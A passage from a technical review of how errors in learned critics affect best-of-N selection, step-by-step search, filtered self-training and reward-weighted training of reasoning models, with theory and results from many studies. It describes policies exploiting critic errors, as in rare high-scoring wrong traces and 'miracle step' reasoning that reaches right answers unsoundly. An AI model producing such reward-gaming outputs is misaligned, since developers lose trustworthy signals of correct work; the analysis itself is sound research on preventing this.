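Dorner and colleagues make this exact with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Near the origin the threshold is so strict that the critic accepts almost nothing. They prove that best-of-N with ever larger N and retrying with an ever stricter threshold approach the same accuracy. To find it, replace T/F in the ceiling formula with the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. (If some correct traces score higher than any wrong trace can, the limit is 100%.)

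They also prove that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that it gets steeper somewhere as the threshold loosens. The rare exploit described earlier, a wrong trace that outscores everything else, makes the curve non-concave. Only exploits pass the strictest thresholds, so the curve's slope at the origin is zero, and accuracy falls to zero as N grows.

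Accuracy at small N is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy at large N, which depends on a different part of the curve. On grade-school problems, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B critics gave the same accuracy when the policy wrote few traces, but their accuracies diverged as the number grew. If the curve is concave, retrying is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of traces. However, best-of-N is easier to run in parallel, and the number of traces it needs is known in advance.

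In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) ran best-of-N in a setting small enough to check every answer. Each of the 60 tasks had a hidden program made of four operations from a set of six, such as "add 1" or "square". A candidate program's true reward was the fraction of eight input–output examples it reproduced when run. The learned critic was a linear model trained on 1,000 labelled random programs per task. It scored candidates by counting their operations and pairs of operations, without running them.

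A single random program had an average true reward of 0.079. When an execution check selected the best program from a batch of N, true reward rose steadily to 0.831 at N = 2,048, so the batch did contain good programs. When the learned critic made the selection, true reward peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048, while the critic's score for its selections kept rising.

The fall did not appear in a larger replication with ten operations and about ten billion possible programs. A similar weak critic levelled off, at 0.191 with N = 256 and 0.184 with N = 4,096. A stronger critic, built from decision trees, kept improving up to N = 4,096, from 0.056 to 0.357. Both still wasted a growing share of the extra computing. At N = 4,096, the weak critic's choices had about 32% of the reward of the execution check's choices, down from 94% at small N, and the strong critic's had 59%.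 In a simple normal model, a critic whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true reward achieves half the gain of a perfect one. The weak critic had about that correlation but achieved well under half, which suggests its errors were not only random noise.

### Coverage, critic error and the best N

The theory in Huang and colleagues explains what sets the turning point. They consider one question, a fixed policy and a fixed critic, and compare the returned trace with what some better target policy would write. Their bounds use these quantities:

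- Regret is the target policy's average true reward minus the average true reward of the method's output.
- R is the largest possible reward, which is 1 if traces are simply right or wrong.
- ε² is the critic's mean squared error, the average of (score − true reward)² over traces from the original policy.
- C is the coverage coefficient. For each trace, take how many times likelier the target policy is to write it than the original policy, and average this ratio over the target policy's traces. A low C means that the original policy already writes good traces fairly often.

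Up to a constant factor, and once N is large enough relative to C, best-of-N satisfies

regret ≲ R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the batch is more likely to contain a good trace. The second term grows, because the system has more chances to pick a trace that the critic scores wrongly. Its form follows from the fact that picking the best of N can make any trace at most N times as likely as before. The average squared error on the chosen traces is therefore at most N × ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that.

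In the rare-exploit example, suppose the critic is almost exact except on the exploit, which occurs in 1 trace in 1,000. Then ε² is about 0.001, which would look excellent in any ordinary test. But at N = 1,000 the second term reaches 1, the full range from wrong to right.

Balancing the two terms gives a best N that grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), ignoring R and logarithms, and a regret of about C^(1/3) × ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that a tighter analysis could not improve the dependence on ε, because for every N there are problems with good coverage where best-of-N has a regret of at least about ε^(2/3). They also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ¼√(C × ε²), which is proportional to ε. If ε becomes a thousand times smaller, this lower bound falls by a factor of 1,000, but the regret guaranteed for best-of-N falls by a factor of only 100.

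Best-of-N does better when no single trace is much likelier under the target policy than under the original. Write C∞ for the largest such ratio. The bound becomes

regret ≲ R × exp(−N/C∞) + √(N × ε²),

and choosing N near C∞ × log(R/ε) brings regret within a logarithmic factor of √(C∞ × ε²).

Right-or-wrong answers fall into this favourable case. If the target is the policy's own correct traces in their original proportions, and a share *p* of all traces is correct, then each correct trace is 1/*p* times as likely under the target as under the policy, so C and C∞ both equal 1/*p*. The recommended N is then about (1/*p*) × log(1/ε). For the rare exploit, this comes to 12 when 30% of traces are correct and 69 when 5% are, close to the true optima of 16 and 77. The close match is partly luck, because constants in bounds like these are usually too loose to trust. But in general, harder problems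 do call for more samples and worse critics for fewer.

### A pessimistic version

In best-of-N, one number controls both how hard the system looks for good traces and how far it trusts the critic. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism:

1. Draw N traces from the policy and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which max(0, (score − λ)/β) averages exactly 1 over these traces. The developer sets β, which controls how cautious the method is.
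3. Use that expression as each trace's weight. Traces that score below λ get zero.
4. Draw a new batch and go through it in order, accepting each trace with probability weight/M, where M = (R − λ)/β is the largest weight any trace could have. Return the first one accepted. (If the whole batch fails, return one more ordinary trace.)

The result is close to the distribution that maximizes average score minus β × D, where D is half the χ² divergence from the original policy. This penalty is largest for traces that the policy almost never writes. The critic has had little chance to learn about those traces, and the method pessimistically discounts their high scores.

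The method never makes a trace much more than M times as likely as before, however large N is. Suppose again that 30% of traces are correct and score 0.9, one in 1,000 is an exploit that scores 1.0, and the rest score 0.1. With β = 0.1, the cut-off λ is about 0.57 and M is about 4.3. The system then returns a correct trace 99.6% of the time and the exploit 0.4% of the time, after about four draws on average. Best-of-N with a very large N would return the exploit every time. With β = 0.0001, however, the pessimistic method also returns only exploits.

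If N is at least of order R/β, apart from a logarithm, the guarantee is

regret ≲ √(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β.

Too much caution increases the middle term, and too much trust in the critic increases the last. With β = √(ε²/C), all three terms equal √(C × ε²), which matches the lower bound for any method up to a constant factor. Extra samples can't raise regret above the guaranteed limit, although performance can get worse if it starts out better than the guarantee. However, the ideal β depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know.

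Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the pessimistic method on mathematics and science questions, using up to 8,192 traces and the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the policy. With the weakest of four critics, best-of-N lowered accuracy on grade-school problems by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method barely changed it (up 0.9%). With the largest critic, best-of-N did slightly better, gaining 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favours pessimism, because it used the best β for the pessimistic method but did not tune N for best-of-N. Pessimism looks most useful as protection against a poor critic and a large N. Huang and colleagues expect it to matter more when the reward also measures whether a proof is sound.

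### Searching step by step

In beam search, the policy writes several possible next steps for each partial trace, and the system keeps only the few extended traces that the critic scores highest (the beam). It repeats this until the traces reach an answer, then returns the one with the highest score.

Pruning partial traces by the critic's score saves the time it would take to finish hopeless ones. But Joo and Klabjan (2026) explain in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that a score that is too low can permanently remove the only partial trace that would have led to the right answer. A score that is too high wastes compute on a dead end. The risk of losing every viable trace grows with each step. If the search has a 98% chance of keeping at least one viable partial trace at each step, it has only a 67% chance of still having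 one after 20 steps.

With a beam of one, the search fails if a single dead end outscores every viable partial trace, and the more dead ends there are, the more likely it is that one will score high by chance. A beam of four is safer because four dead ends must outscore every viable trace at once. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also attributes search failures to bad selection. It tested whether partial traces were viable by having the policy finish them many times, then checked whether the critic kept a viable one when it had the choice.

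Early scores have the most influence on the outcome but are the least reliable. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured this in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and its matching step critic. The correlation between score and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a trace and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 72.7% for best-of-8, 71.9% for the best form of beam search and 71.4% for majority voting. The difference between best-of-8 and beam search was not significant, but beam search generated considerably more text. At least one of eight ordinary traces was correct 79.8% of the time, so the model sometimes found correct answers that the critic failed to pick.

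Small biases can also build up along a trace. In an example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), a policy writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and every string without a *c* is correct. If the critic overvalues partial strings ending in *a* by 10%, a method that picks each letter in proportion to the critic's values writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This bias is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 the number of *a*'s is almost five standard deviations too high. The strings are all still correct, but they are less varied. In a second example, the critic's value lags one step behind, so it doesn't help in choosing the current step but could show that the last one was poor.

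Letting the search undo steps may limit the effect of critic errors. Rohatgi and colleagues' method sometimes deletes the latest step, with a probability that depends on the critic's values. They prove that, for a broad class of critic errors, this stops the errors from growing with length. They tested the method on tasks such as balanced brackets and Python test cases, so its value for long mathematical reasoning is less clear.

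Joo and Klabjan instead change which partial traces the beam keeps. The critic tends to make the same errors on similar partial traces, so their method keeps some lower-scoring traces for variety. Without retraining, it improved on ordinary critic-guided search by 17–35% on average and beat the other methods they tested in 14 of 16 settings. Search with an imperfect critic can evidently beat best-of-N, provided it doesn't choose traces by score alone.

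### When a gate helps, and how to choose N

A gate can help most when the policy's correct traces are too rare to win a majority vote but the critic can recognise them. In Iyengar's example from competition mathematics, majority voting over one model's traces stayed near 43% accuracy, even with enough traces that 98% of problems had at least one correct answer. Whether a critic can close such a gap depends on the subject. With traces from a larger model, choosing the trace with the highest combined score from many weak critics gave 86–93% on a mathematics benchmark. The same method gave about 43% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which was worse than using a single language-model judge as a pass-or-fail gate.

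Weighting each solution's vote by its critic score can be safer than picking the highest-scoring solution (best-of-N). *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) found that weighted voting consistently beat both majority voting and best-of-N on a set of competition problems when a small model wrote eight or more solutions per problem.

A strict gate works well only with several traces to choose from. Iyengar studied a software-repair agent that fixed 32.5% of issues with a single attempt. Adding a critic with a threshold of 0.5 cut the rate to 25.1%, because the critic rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. The best policy was no gate for one attempt, a lenient gate for two, and a stricter gate for four or more.

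Repeating the critic's judgment helps only if its mistakes vary. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of relying on one raised accuracy on GPQA by 4.8 percentage points at N = 64. It made almost no difference on the mathematics benchmark, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Iyengar chooses N and the threshold by running a pilot. The developer collects perhaps 32 traces per problem on a sample of problems, labels which are correct, and records the critic's verdicts. The developer then uses formulas like the one for retrying to predict accuracy for each combination of N, threshold and number of critic calls, and picks the best combination that fits the budget. On new problems, some version of this method always came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as "use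 the strongest model", lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

The pilot needs repeating when the policy changes. For 16 of 19 learned critics, a stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than a weaker model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

A pilot, like any small test of the critic, can also miss a rare exploit, so it is safest to keep N within the range where someone has checked the selected answers directly.

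## The critic as a gate on training data

When a critic filters training data instead of answers, its mistakes carry over into what the policy writes next. The same critic usually filters those new traces too.

### Filtered self-training

The basic loop has four steps:

1. The policy writes several traces for each problem in a training set.
2. The critic accepts or rejects each trace.
3. The developer fine-tunes the policy on the accepted traces, which makes it more likely to write similar ones.
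4. The updated policy starts again at step 1.

Each pass through the loop is called a round. If a policy solves a certain kind of problem in one of five attempts, training on its successes can teach it to solve such problems more often. The loop adds no outside solutions, so it mostly makes some of the policy's existing behaviour more common.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* that most methods of this kind keep a trace whenever its final answer matches the answer key. In one of Zhang's examples, a trace contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the right answer, 45, so it passes a filter on the final answer. Filtering on the reasoning would reject this trace, but it is harder to do. A simple program can check arithmetic, but deciding whether a step makes sense usually takes a learned critic.

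### A hundred rounds with the same critic

Suppose 30% of a policy's traces are correct, 69% contain ordinary errors and 1% contain plausible errors, such as a polished proof that assumes its own conclusion. The critic accepts 90% of the correct traces, 10% of those with ordinary errors and 95% of those with plausible errors. After each round, the policy produces the three kinds of trace in the same proportions as the accepted traces.

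| Rounds completed | Correct | Ordinary errors | Plausible errors | Critic's acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 35% |
| 1 | 77% | 20% | 3% | 74% |
| 2 | 94% | 3% | 3% | 88% |
| 4 | 96% | under 0.1% | 4% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 90% |
| 50 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 92% |
| 100 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 94% |

The first few rounds remove almost all the ordinary errors, leaving mostly correct traces and plausible errors. The critic passes plausible errors slightly more often than correct traces, so each round multiplies the odds of a correct trace against a plausible error by 0.90/0.95. These odds start at 30 to 1 and fall to 1 to 1 after about 63 rounds.

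The acceptance rate rises throughout, even while the correct share falls. The score–truth gap is −6 percentage points after round 4, when the critic is rejecting some good traces, and +83 points after round 100.

The policy's final state depends on which kind of trace the critic accepts most often, not on the critic's overall false-positive rate, which is 11% at the start. If the critic accepted 85% of plausible errors instead of 95%, the share of correct traces would keep rising toward 100%.

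The decline is slow only because the critic accepts correct traces and plausible errors at similar rates, 90% and 95%. If a stricter critic accepted 60% of correct traces and still accepted 95% of plausible errors, the correct share would peak at 87% after three rounds and fall below half after eight. Rejecting correct traces only reduces the amount of data in a single round, but over many rounds it can also make errors the majority.

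The example makes three strong assumptions. First, the refit policy copies the accepted proportions exactly, whereas real fine-tuning generalises and might spread a plausible error to new problems or fail to learn it. Second, the critic never changes. Third, its verdict on each trace is a fresh draw, so it rejects a tenth of the correct traces in every round. If the critic always gave the same verdict on the same trace, and the policy only repeated accepted traces word for word, nothing would change after the first round. Real training also rarely runs for close to 100 rounds.

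### Where repeated filtering leads

A model trained repeatedly on its own output can get steadily worse, an effect called model collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a critic can prevent this. Their theory uses linear regression, where a number *y* is a weighted sum of inputs *x* plus random noise, and the model has to estimate the true weights, θ\*.

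The critic has its own idea of the weights. It "knows" that they lie within a distance *r* of some centre θ_c, and it accepts a generated example if

|*y* − *x*·θ_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ_c,

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of the input vector and σ_c is an allowance for noise. A small *r* makes the critic strict. The distance between θ_c and θ\* is its bias. The model never sees θ_c or *r*, only which examples the critic accepts.

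The proof breaks the problem into separate estimates of a single number, and this simpler case shows how it works. Suppose a model has to estimate the average of a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of 1. It starts from the average of *n*₀ real measurements, so its expected squared error is 1/*n*₀. It then generates new measurements around its own estimate, the critic keeps those inside an interval, and the model takes the average of the *n*₁ that remain. The expected squared error becomes approximately

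*m*₂/*n*₁ + *m*₁² + (*m*₂² + *m*₁*m*₃)/*n*₀.

Here *m*₁ is the shift in the true distribution's mean after the critic restricts it to the interval, *m*₂ is the variance of the restricted distribution, and *m*₃ is its third central moment, which measures lopsidedness.

If the interval is centred on the true average, *m*₁ and *m*₃ are zero. An interval of one standard deviation on either side gives *m*₂ = 0.29. With 100 real measurements and plenty of synthetic ones, a single round cuts the squared error from 0.01 to about 0.0008, as if the model had been fitted to almost 1,200 real measurements. The extra information comes from the critic, whose interval shows roughly where the average is.

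If the interval is off-centre, *m*₁² adds an error that more synthetic data cannot remove. In this example, a round of filtering makes the estimate worse if the critic's centre is off by more than about 0.13 standard deviations. The model's own starting error is typically about 0.1, so the critic only has to be about as accurate as the model to be useful.

Without a critic, each round adds sampling noise to the estimate, and the noise accumulates. With a critic, each round also moves the estimate toward the centre of the interval. Yi and colleagues call this point the critic's "knowledge center" and prove that the estimate converges to it if the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit. After *k* rounds, the expected squared distance from the centre is at most ρ^(2*k*) times the starting squared distance, plus a term for sampling noise, where ρ is less than 1.

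Strictness affects ρ, and so the speed of convergence, but not the centre. In the single-number case, with an interval of one standard deviation on either side, each round leaves at most 29% of the remaining distance to the centre, so four rounds are enough to close 99% of it. With an interval of two standard deviations, each round leaves up to 77%, and closing 99% can take 18 rounds.

The estimate can also pass close to the true average on its way to the critic's centre. Suppose the true average is 0, the model starts at −0.10 and the critic's centre is at 0.05. With the wider interval, and ignoring sampling noise, the estimate is −0.066, −0.040, −0.019 and −0.004 after the first four rounds, then crosses zero and settles at 0.05. The final estimate is closer to the true average than the first but much further from it than the fourth.

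A critic that sets only an upper or only a lower limit has no centre, and Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate then drifts without bound. Many reasoning critics may be closer to this case, because they reject traces for scoring too low but never for scoring too high.

The theorem applies to a model with one true set of weights and to synthetic inputs chosen in a convenient pattern, though simulations with random inputs gave similar results. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single true model. But the three-class example behaves similarly, with the policy moving toward whatever output the critic accepts most often, whether or not it is correct.

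### Tests on digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 of them. A separate critic, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, then chose the most realistic 10% of the generator's images of each digit for the next round of training.

They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. With a critic trained on all 60,000 images, the best filtered generator reached an FID of 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on those images. Without filtering, quality deteriorated badly. Critics trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with weak critics the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

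A second measure, the negative evidence lower bound (ELBO), showed the reversal that the theory predicts. It measures how poorly the generator accounts for real test images, so lower is better. It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened to about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. FID kept improving in the later rounds. The critic selected for realistic-looking digits, and the generator got better at producing them while getting worse at covering the full range of real handwriting.

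The strong critic had seen 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator. When the generator also started with all 60,000, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved FID. A critic may therefore do little to improve a policy if it was trained on no more data than the policy was.

The other test used XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model (135 million parameters) on an eighth of the training set. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and they kept for retraining the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining left them roughly where they started. This filter compared each summary with a human-written one, so the experiment doesn't show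 what a learned critic would do.

### When an accurate critic is too strict

A follow-up, Sheen and Zhou's *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), also studies linear regression, but its critic compares each generated answer with the true value and accepts it if the error is at most a threshold δ. Even with this perfect information, a stricter threshold can make the trained model worse.

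This is possible because the filter selects questions as well as answers. If the model's answers to a question vary widely, some of them happen to cancel out its mistake, and the critic keeps those. When this variation is large compared with the threshold δ, and the model updates all its weights, the squared error left over from the original model scales with the fourth power of δ, so halving δ cuts that error to about a sixteenth.

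If the answers to a question vary by much less than δ, the critic can't distinguish the good ones from the bad. At best it accepts the questions that the model already answers well and rejects the others, so filtering removes little of the original error. Reducing δ below the size of the variation makes filtering effective again when the model updates all its weights, but the critic then accepts fewer examples. Some randomness in the answers therefore helps, but too much adds noise. Sheen and Zhou compare this randomness to a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how varied its outputs are.

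They also consider fine-tuning that updates only some of the weights, which developers often do to save memory. The frozen weights keep their errors, and a strict threshold leaves fewer examples to average out their effects. As the threshold tightens, the error can fall and then rise again. In their analysis, the two effects balance at a threshold of around √(*f*/*n*), where *f* is the number of frozen weights and *n* is the number of real training examples. With 10 frozen weights and 2,000 examples, that is about 0.07.

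An exact filter can change the mix of problems in reasoning data. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 60% of traces correct, and half are hard, with 2% correct. If the policy generates eight traces per problem and the filter keeps every correct one, 97% of the kept traces are for easy problems.

In a 2021 study, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao, who later led the over-optimisation measurements described above, used a classifier to filter web text for training a language model. Aggressive filtering made the model worse on many tasks. Gao suspected Goodhart's law, since the classifier's score was only a proxy for useful text.

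### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A filter that checks only final answers makes a systematic error, even if its answer key is perfect, because it accepts unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined such traces from a model with 4 billion parameters and sorted the flaws in the reasoning into six types.

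| Type | What goes wrong | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and declares a rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Jumps to the correct result with no valid derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes without proof that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
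| Irrelevant errors | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 |

Some of these mistakes would do more harm than others as training data. A sign error that doesn't affect the answer is a small flaw in an otherwise useful trace, but a miracle step teaches the policy to write down an answer it hasn't derived.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised some of the problems and their answers from its original training data. They made it answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely replies. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. This fits their suspicion, but it is only a correlation.

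Sampling more traces makes the issue worse, because it gives the policy more chances to reach the right answer by a bad route. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model produced at least one right answer to about 58% of the problems when it could write 1,024 traces for each. It produced a right answer with sound reasoning for only 26.7%. For more than half of the problems with a right answer, then, a filter on final answers would have kept only unsound traces. (Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the soundness. It agreed well but not perfectly with human experts.)

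Stronger models from 2025 had the same problem on 32 questions, chosen because the smaller model's reasoning was unsound every time it answered them correctly. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

Learned critics were not very good at finding these traces. Mang and colleagues compared three critics by F1 score, which combines the share of unsound traces that a critic flags with the share of flagged traces that are unsound. A process reward model scored 0.38, a language model given a list of flaw types scored 0.55, and a critic trained to apply a separate rubric to each problem scored 0.69. Of the traces that received the rubric critic's top score, 17.6% were unsound, so a stricter threshold could not have removed them.

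### Checking the steps over five rounds

Zhang tested whether filtering out unsound traces improves self-training. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, generated eight traces for each of 7,473 grade-school word problems. Zhang compared four rules for deciding which traces to keep and ran each for five rounds.

The strictest rule required a right answer that also passed three further checks. A program recalculated every piece of arithmetic it could find and required at least 80% of it to be correct. It also looked for quantities that changed value without explanation, and for impossible results such as a negative number of people.

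| Rule | Kept in round 1 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random trace per problem | 7,473 | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Answer matches the majority | 47,561 | 80.5% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| Answer matches the key | 46,836 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Right answer and sound steps | 30,983 | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

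Checking the steps removed about a third of the traces with right answers. Accuracy was slightly lower than with the answer key in the first round, but higher from the second round on. With the two rules based only on answers, accuracy peaked in round 3 and then fell by about a point. Zhang reports differences of one to two points between repeated evaluations of the same model, so that drop could be noise, but the five-point difference in round 5 probably isn't.

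The gain also carried over to 500 harder competition problems that Zhang had not used for training. Accuracy rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with the step checks and to 46.2% with the answer key. The majority rule, which needs no key, reached 48.0%.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The unfiltered policy trained on less than a sixth as much data as the policy filtered by answer, so the lack of filtering may not explain all of its decline. The test also limited each trace to 2,048 tokens (word fragments). That is short for a model of this kind, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit.

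Zhang also reports that a growing share of the right answers passed the step checks. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the policy was trained on traces that had passed those same checks. A trace also passed the arithmetic check automatically if it contained no arithmetic that the program could read. Accuracy on new problems is better evidence, since the filter never used it.

These checks were fixed rules, and on simple word problems it may be easier for a policy to satisfy such rules than to exploit gaps in them. A learned critic would cover more kinds of mistake, but results from Mang and colleagues suggest it would also miss many of them.

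### When does filtering pay?

Filtering throws away data, and the rejected traces can still contain useful work. Two studies compared training on filtered and unfiltered traces from a stronger model. Each used a single round of training, which separates the value of filtering from the effects of repeated rounds.

*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built software tasks for command-line agents. A strong model attempted each task, and another agent wrote tests to decide whether the attempt had succeeded. The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the traces of either all the attempts or only those that passed.

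| Tasks | Traces before filtering | After filtering | Score without filter | Score with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within one codebase | 35,100 | 25,400 | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| Across two codebases | 7,100 | 3,500 | 53.2% | 55.4% |

The untrained model scored 46.2%, so most of the gain came from training on the traces, not from filtering them. Filtering made no clear difference on the easier tasks, where 72% of the traces passed. It helped more on the harder tasks, where 49% passed, but scores varied by two to three points between runs, so even that gain is only suggestive. In both cases, the model trained on filtered traces did at least as well with much less data.

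Discarding failures helped even less in the second study. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model either on 2,500 solutions to competition problems or on only the 768 of them that a critic with a reference solution had accepted. Accuracy on AIME problems was 60.6% with all the solutions and 59.9% with only the accepted ones. The average score on olympiad proofs was 0.97 out of 7 with all the solutions and 1.04 with only the accepted ones.

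Repairing failed traces worked better. When a trace got stuck, a second model cut out the failed part and inserted a hint, and the first model continued from there. This produced 2,130 accepted traces. A model trained on them scored 61.5% on AIME and averaged 1.21 on proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues then removed 121 of these traces for specific defects, such as damage from an automatic shortening step. AIME accuracy rose to 64.4%, and of 1,440 proofs, the number scoring at least 6 out of 7 rose from 25 to 41. The average proof score fell slightly, to 1.15. A small filter aimed at known defects seems to have helped more than a filter that removed more than two-thirds of the data, though chance may explain part of the small AIME difference.

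The decision to keep a failure in an agent's training data can depend on what happens next. Li and colleagues warn that datasets of clean successes often leave out failed actions, retries and recoveries, which show an agent how to respond when something goes wrong. Wu and colleagues kept failed stages of a longer session if the agent later recovered. About 70% of the 3,079 long sessions in their training data contain a failure that the agent later repaired.

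These results suggest that filtering helps most when a large share of the traces is wrong or when training will run for several rounds. If most traces are already good and there is only one round, the main benefit may be a smaller training set.

### Loss of diversity

Even a filter that never accepts a wrong trace can make a policy's output less varied. Suppose a policy uses two valid methods equally often, and the critic accepts 90% of traces that use the familiar method and 80% of those that use the unusual one. If the policy's output after each round matches the proportions in the accepted traces, as in the three-class example, the unusual method falls from half of the traces to 9% after 20 rounds. Every trace is still correct, so an accuracy test would not reveal the change.

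Methods can also disappear by chance. If 1 correct trace in 100 uses a rare method, and a round keeps 100 traces for that kind of problem, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses it. A policy that only imitates the kept traces would then lose the method permanently. This can happen without a critic, but filtering makes it more likely by keeping fewer traces.

Zhang measured variety by how much the wording of different traces for the same problem overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between the first and fifth rounds, the overlap rose from 0.32 to 0.64 without filtering, from 0.31 to 0.41 with answer-key filtering, and from 0.30 to 0.35 with step-check filtering. Step-check filtering therefore preserved the most variety, perhaps because it removed shortcuts that would otherwise have spread. Overlap in wording is only a rough measure of variety, however, since two traces can describe the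 same method in different words.

A policy that has lost variety gains less from best-of-N and search, because its extra attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes. It also gives the next round of filtering less to choose from. In the MNIST experiment, Yi and colleagues kept the top 10% of images for each digit, because otherwise the digits that were easiest to generate would have crowded out the rest. Their critic still rejected unusual examples within each digit more often. For reasoning, the equivalent would be keeping a set number of traces for each problem, which would keep hard problems in the training data but could still remove unusual ways of solving them.

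## The critic as a weight in training

When a critic's score weights the training traces instead of filtering them, the harm from the critic's mistakes depends on where the score enters the update.

### Four places for a score

A score used as a loss weight scales a trace's contribution to ordinary fine-tuning. The developer collects traces from some sampler, often the policy itself before training, and trains the policy to imitate each trace in proportion to its weight. This pulls the policy toward a distribution proportional to the sampler's probability times the weight. Suppose 30% of the traces are correct, and the weights are 0.9 for correct traces and 0.1 for wrong ones. The target distribution is then 79% correct, the same as with a gate that accepts 90% of correct traces and 10% of wrong ones. The target depends on the sampler as well as the scores, as *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann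 Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) points out.

When the critic's score is used as a reward, the policy learns to generate traces that score higher. Each new batch comes from the updated policy, so a preference in the score that would skew fine-tuning once skews training again at every step.

A baseline is a number that the developer subtracts from the reward, usually an estimate of how well the policy does on that problem. The result is called the advantage. Training makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and traces with a negative advantage less likely. A critic can supply the reward, the baseline or the whole advantage.

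### Errors in a baseline and errors in a reward

The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters:

∇J = E[(*r*(*y*) − *b*) ∇log π(*y*)]

Here J is the average reward, *y* is a trace written by the policy π, *r*(*y*) is its reward and *b* is the baseline. The last factor, ∇log π(*y*), is the direction that makes *y* more likely. The baseline's contribution to the average is

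E[*b* ∇log π(*y*)] = *b* Σ π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*) = *b* Σ ∇π(*y*) = *b* ∇1 = 0.

The baseline's expected contribution to the gradient is zero because the probabilities of all traces add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The baseline can differ between problems and can be badly wrong, but it must not depend on the trace whose reward it adjusts.

A reward error that depends on the trace does not cancel. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of writing a correct trace, and 30% of traces are currently correct. Then ∇log π is 0.7 for a correct trace and −0.3 for a wrong one.

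| Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Baseline | Average update | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.21 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | +0.21 | 1.97 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.39 |

A sensible baseline makes single updates much less noisy and an absurd one makes them much noisier, but neither changes the average update. In the last row, the critic scores wrong traces slightly higher than correct ones, so the policy learns to write more wrong traces. Collecting more traces would make it learn this more reliably.

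### The distribution that training aims for

Let β be the coefficient of the KL penalty that many developers subtract from the reward, and let π₀ be the policy before training. The best possible policy under this objective is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z,

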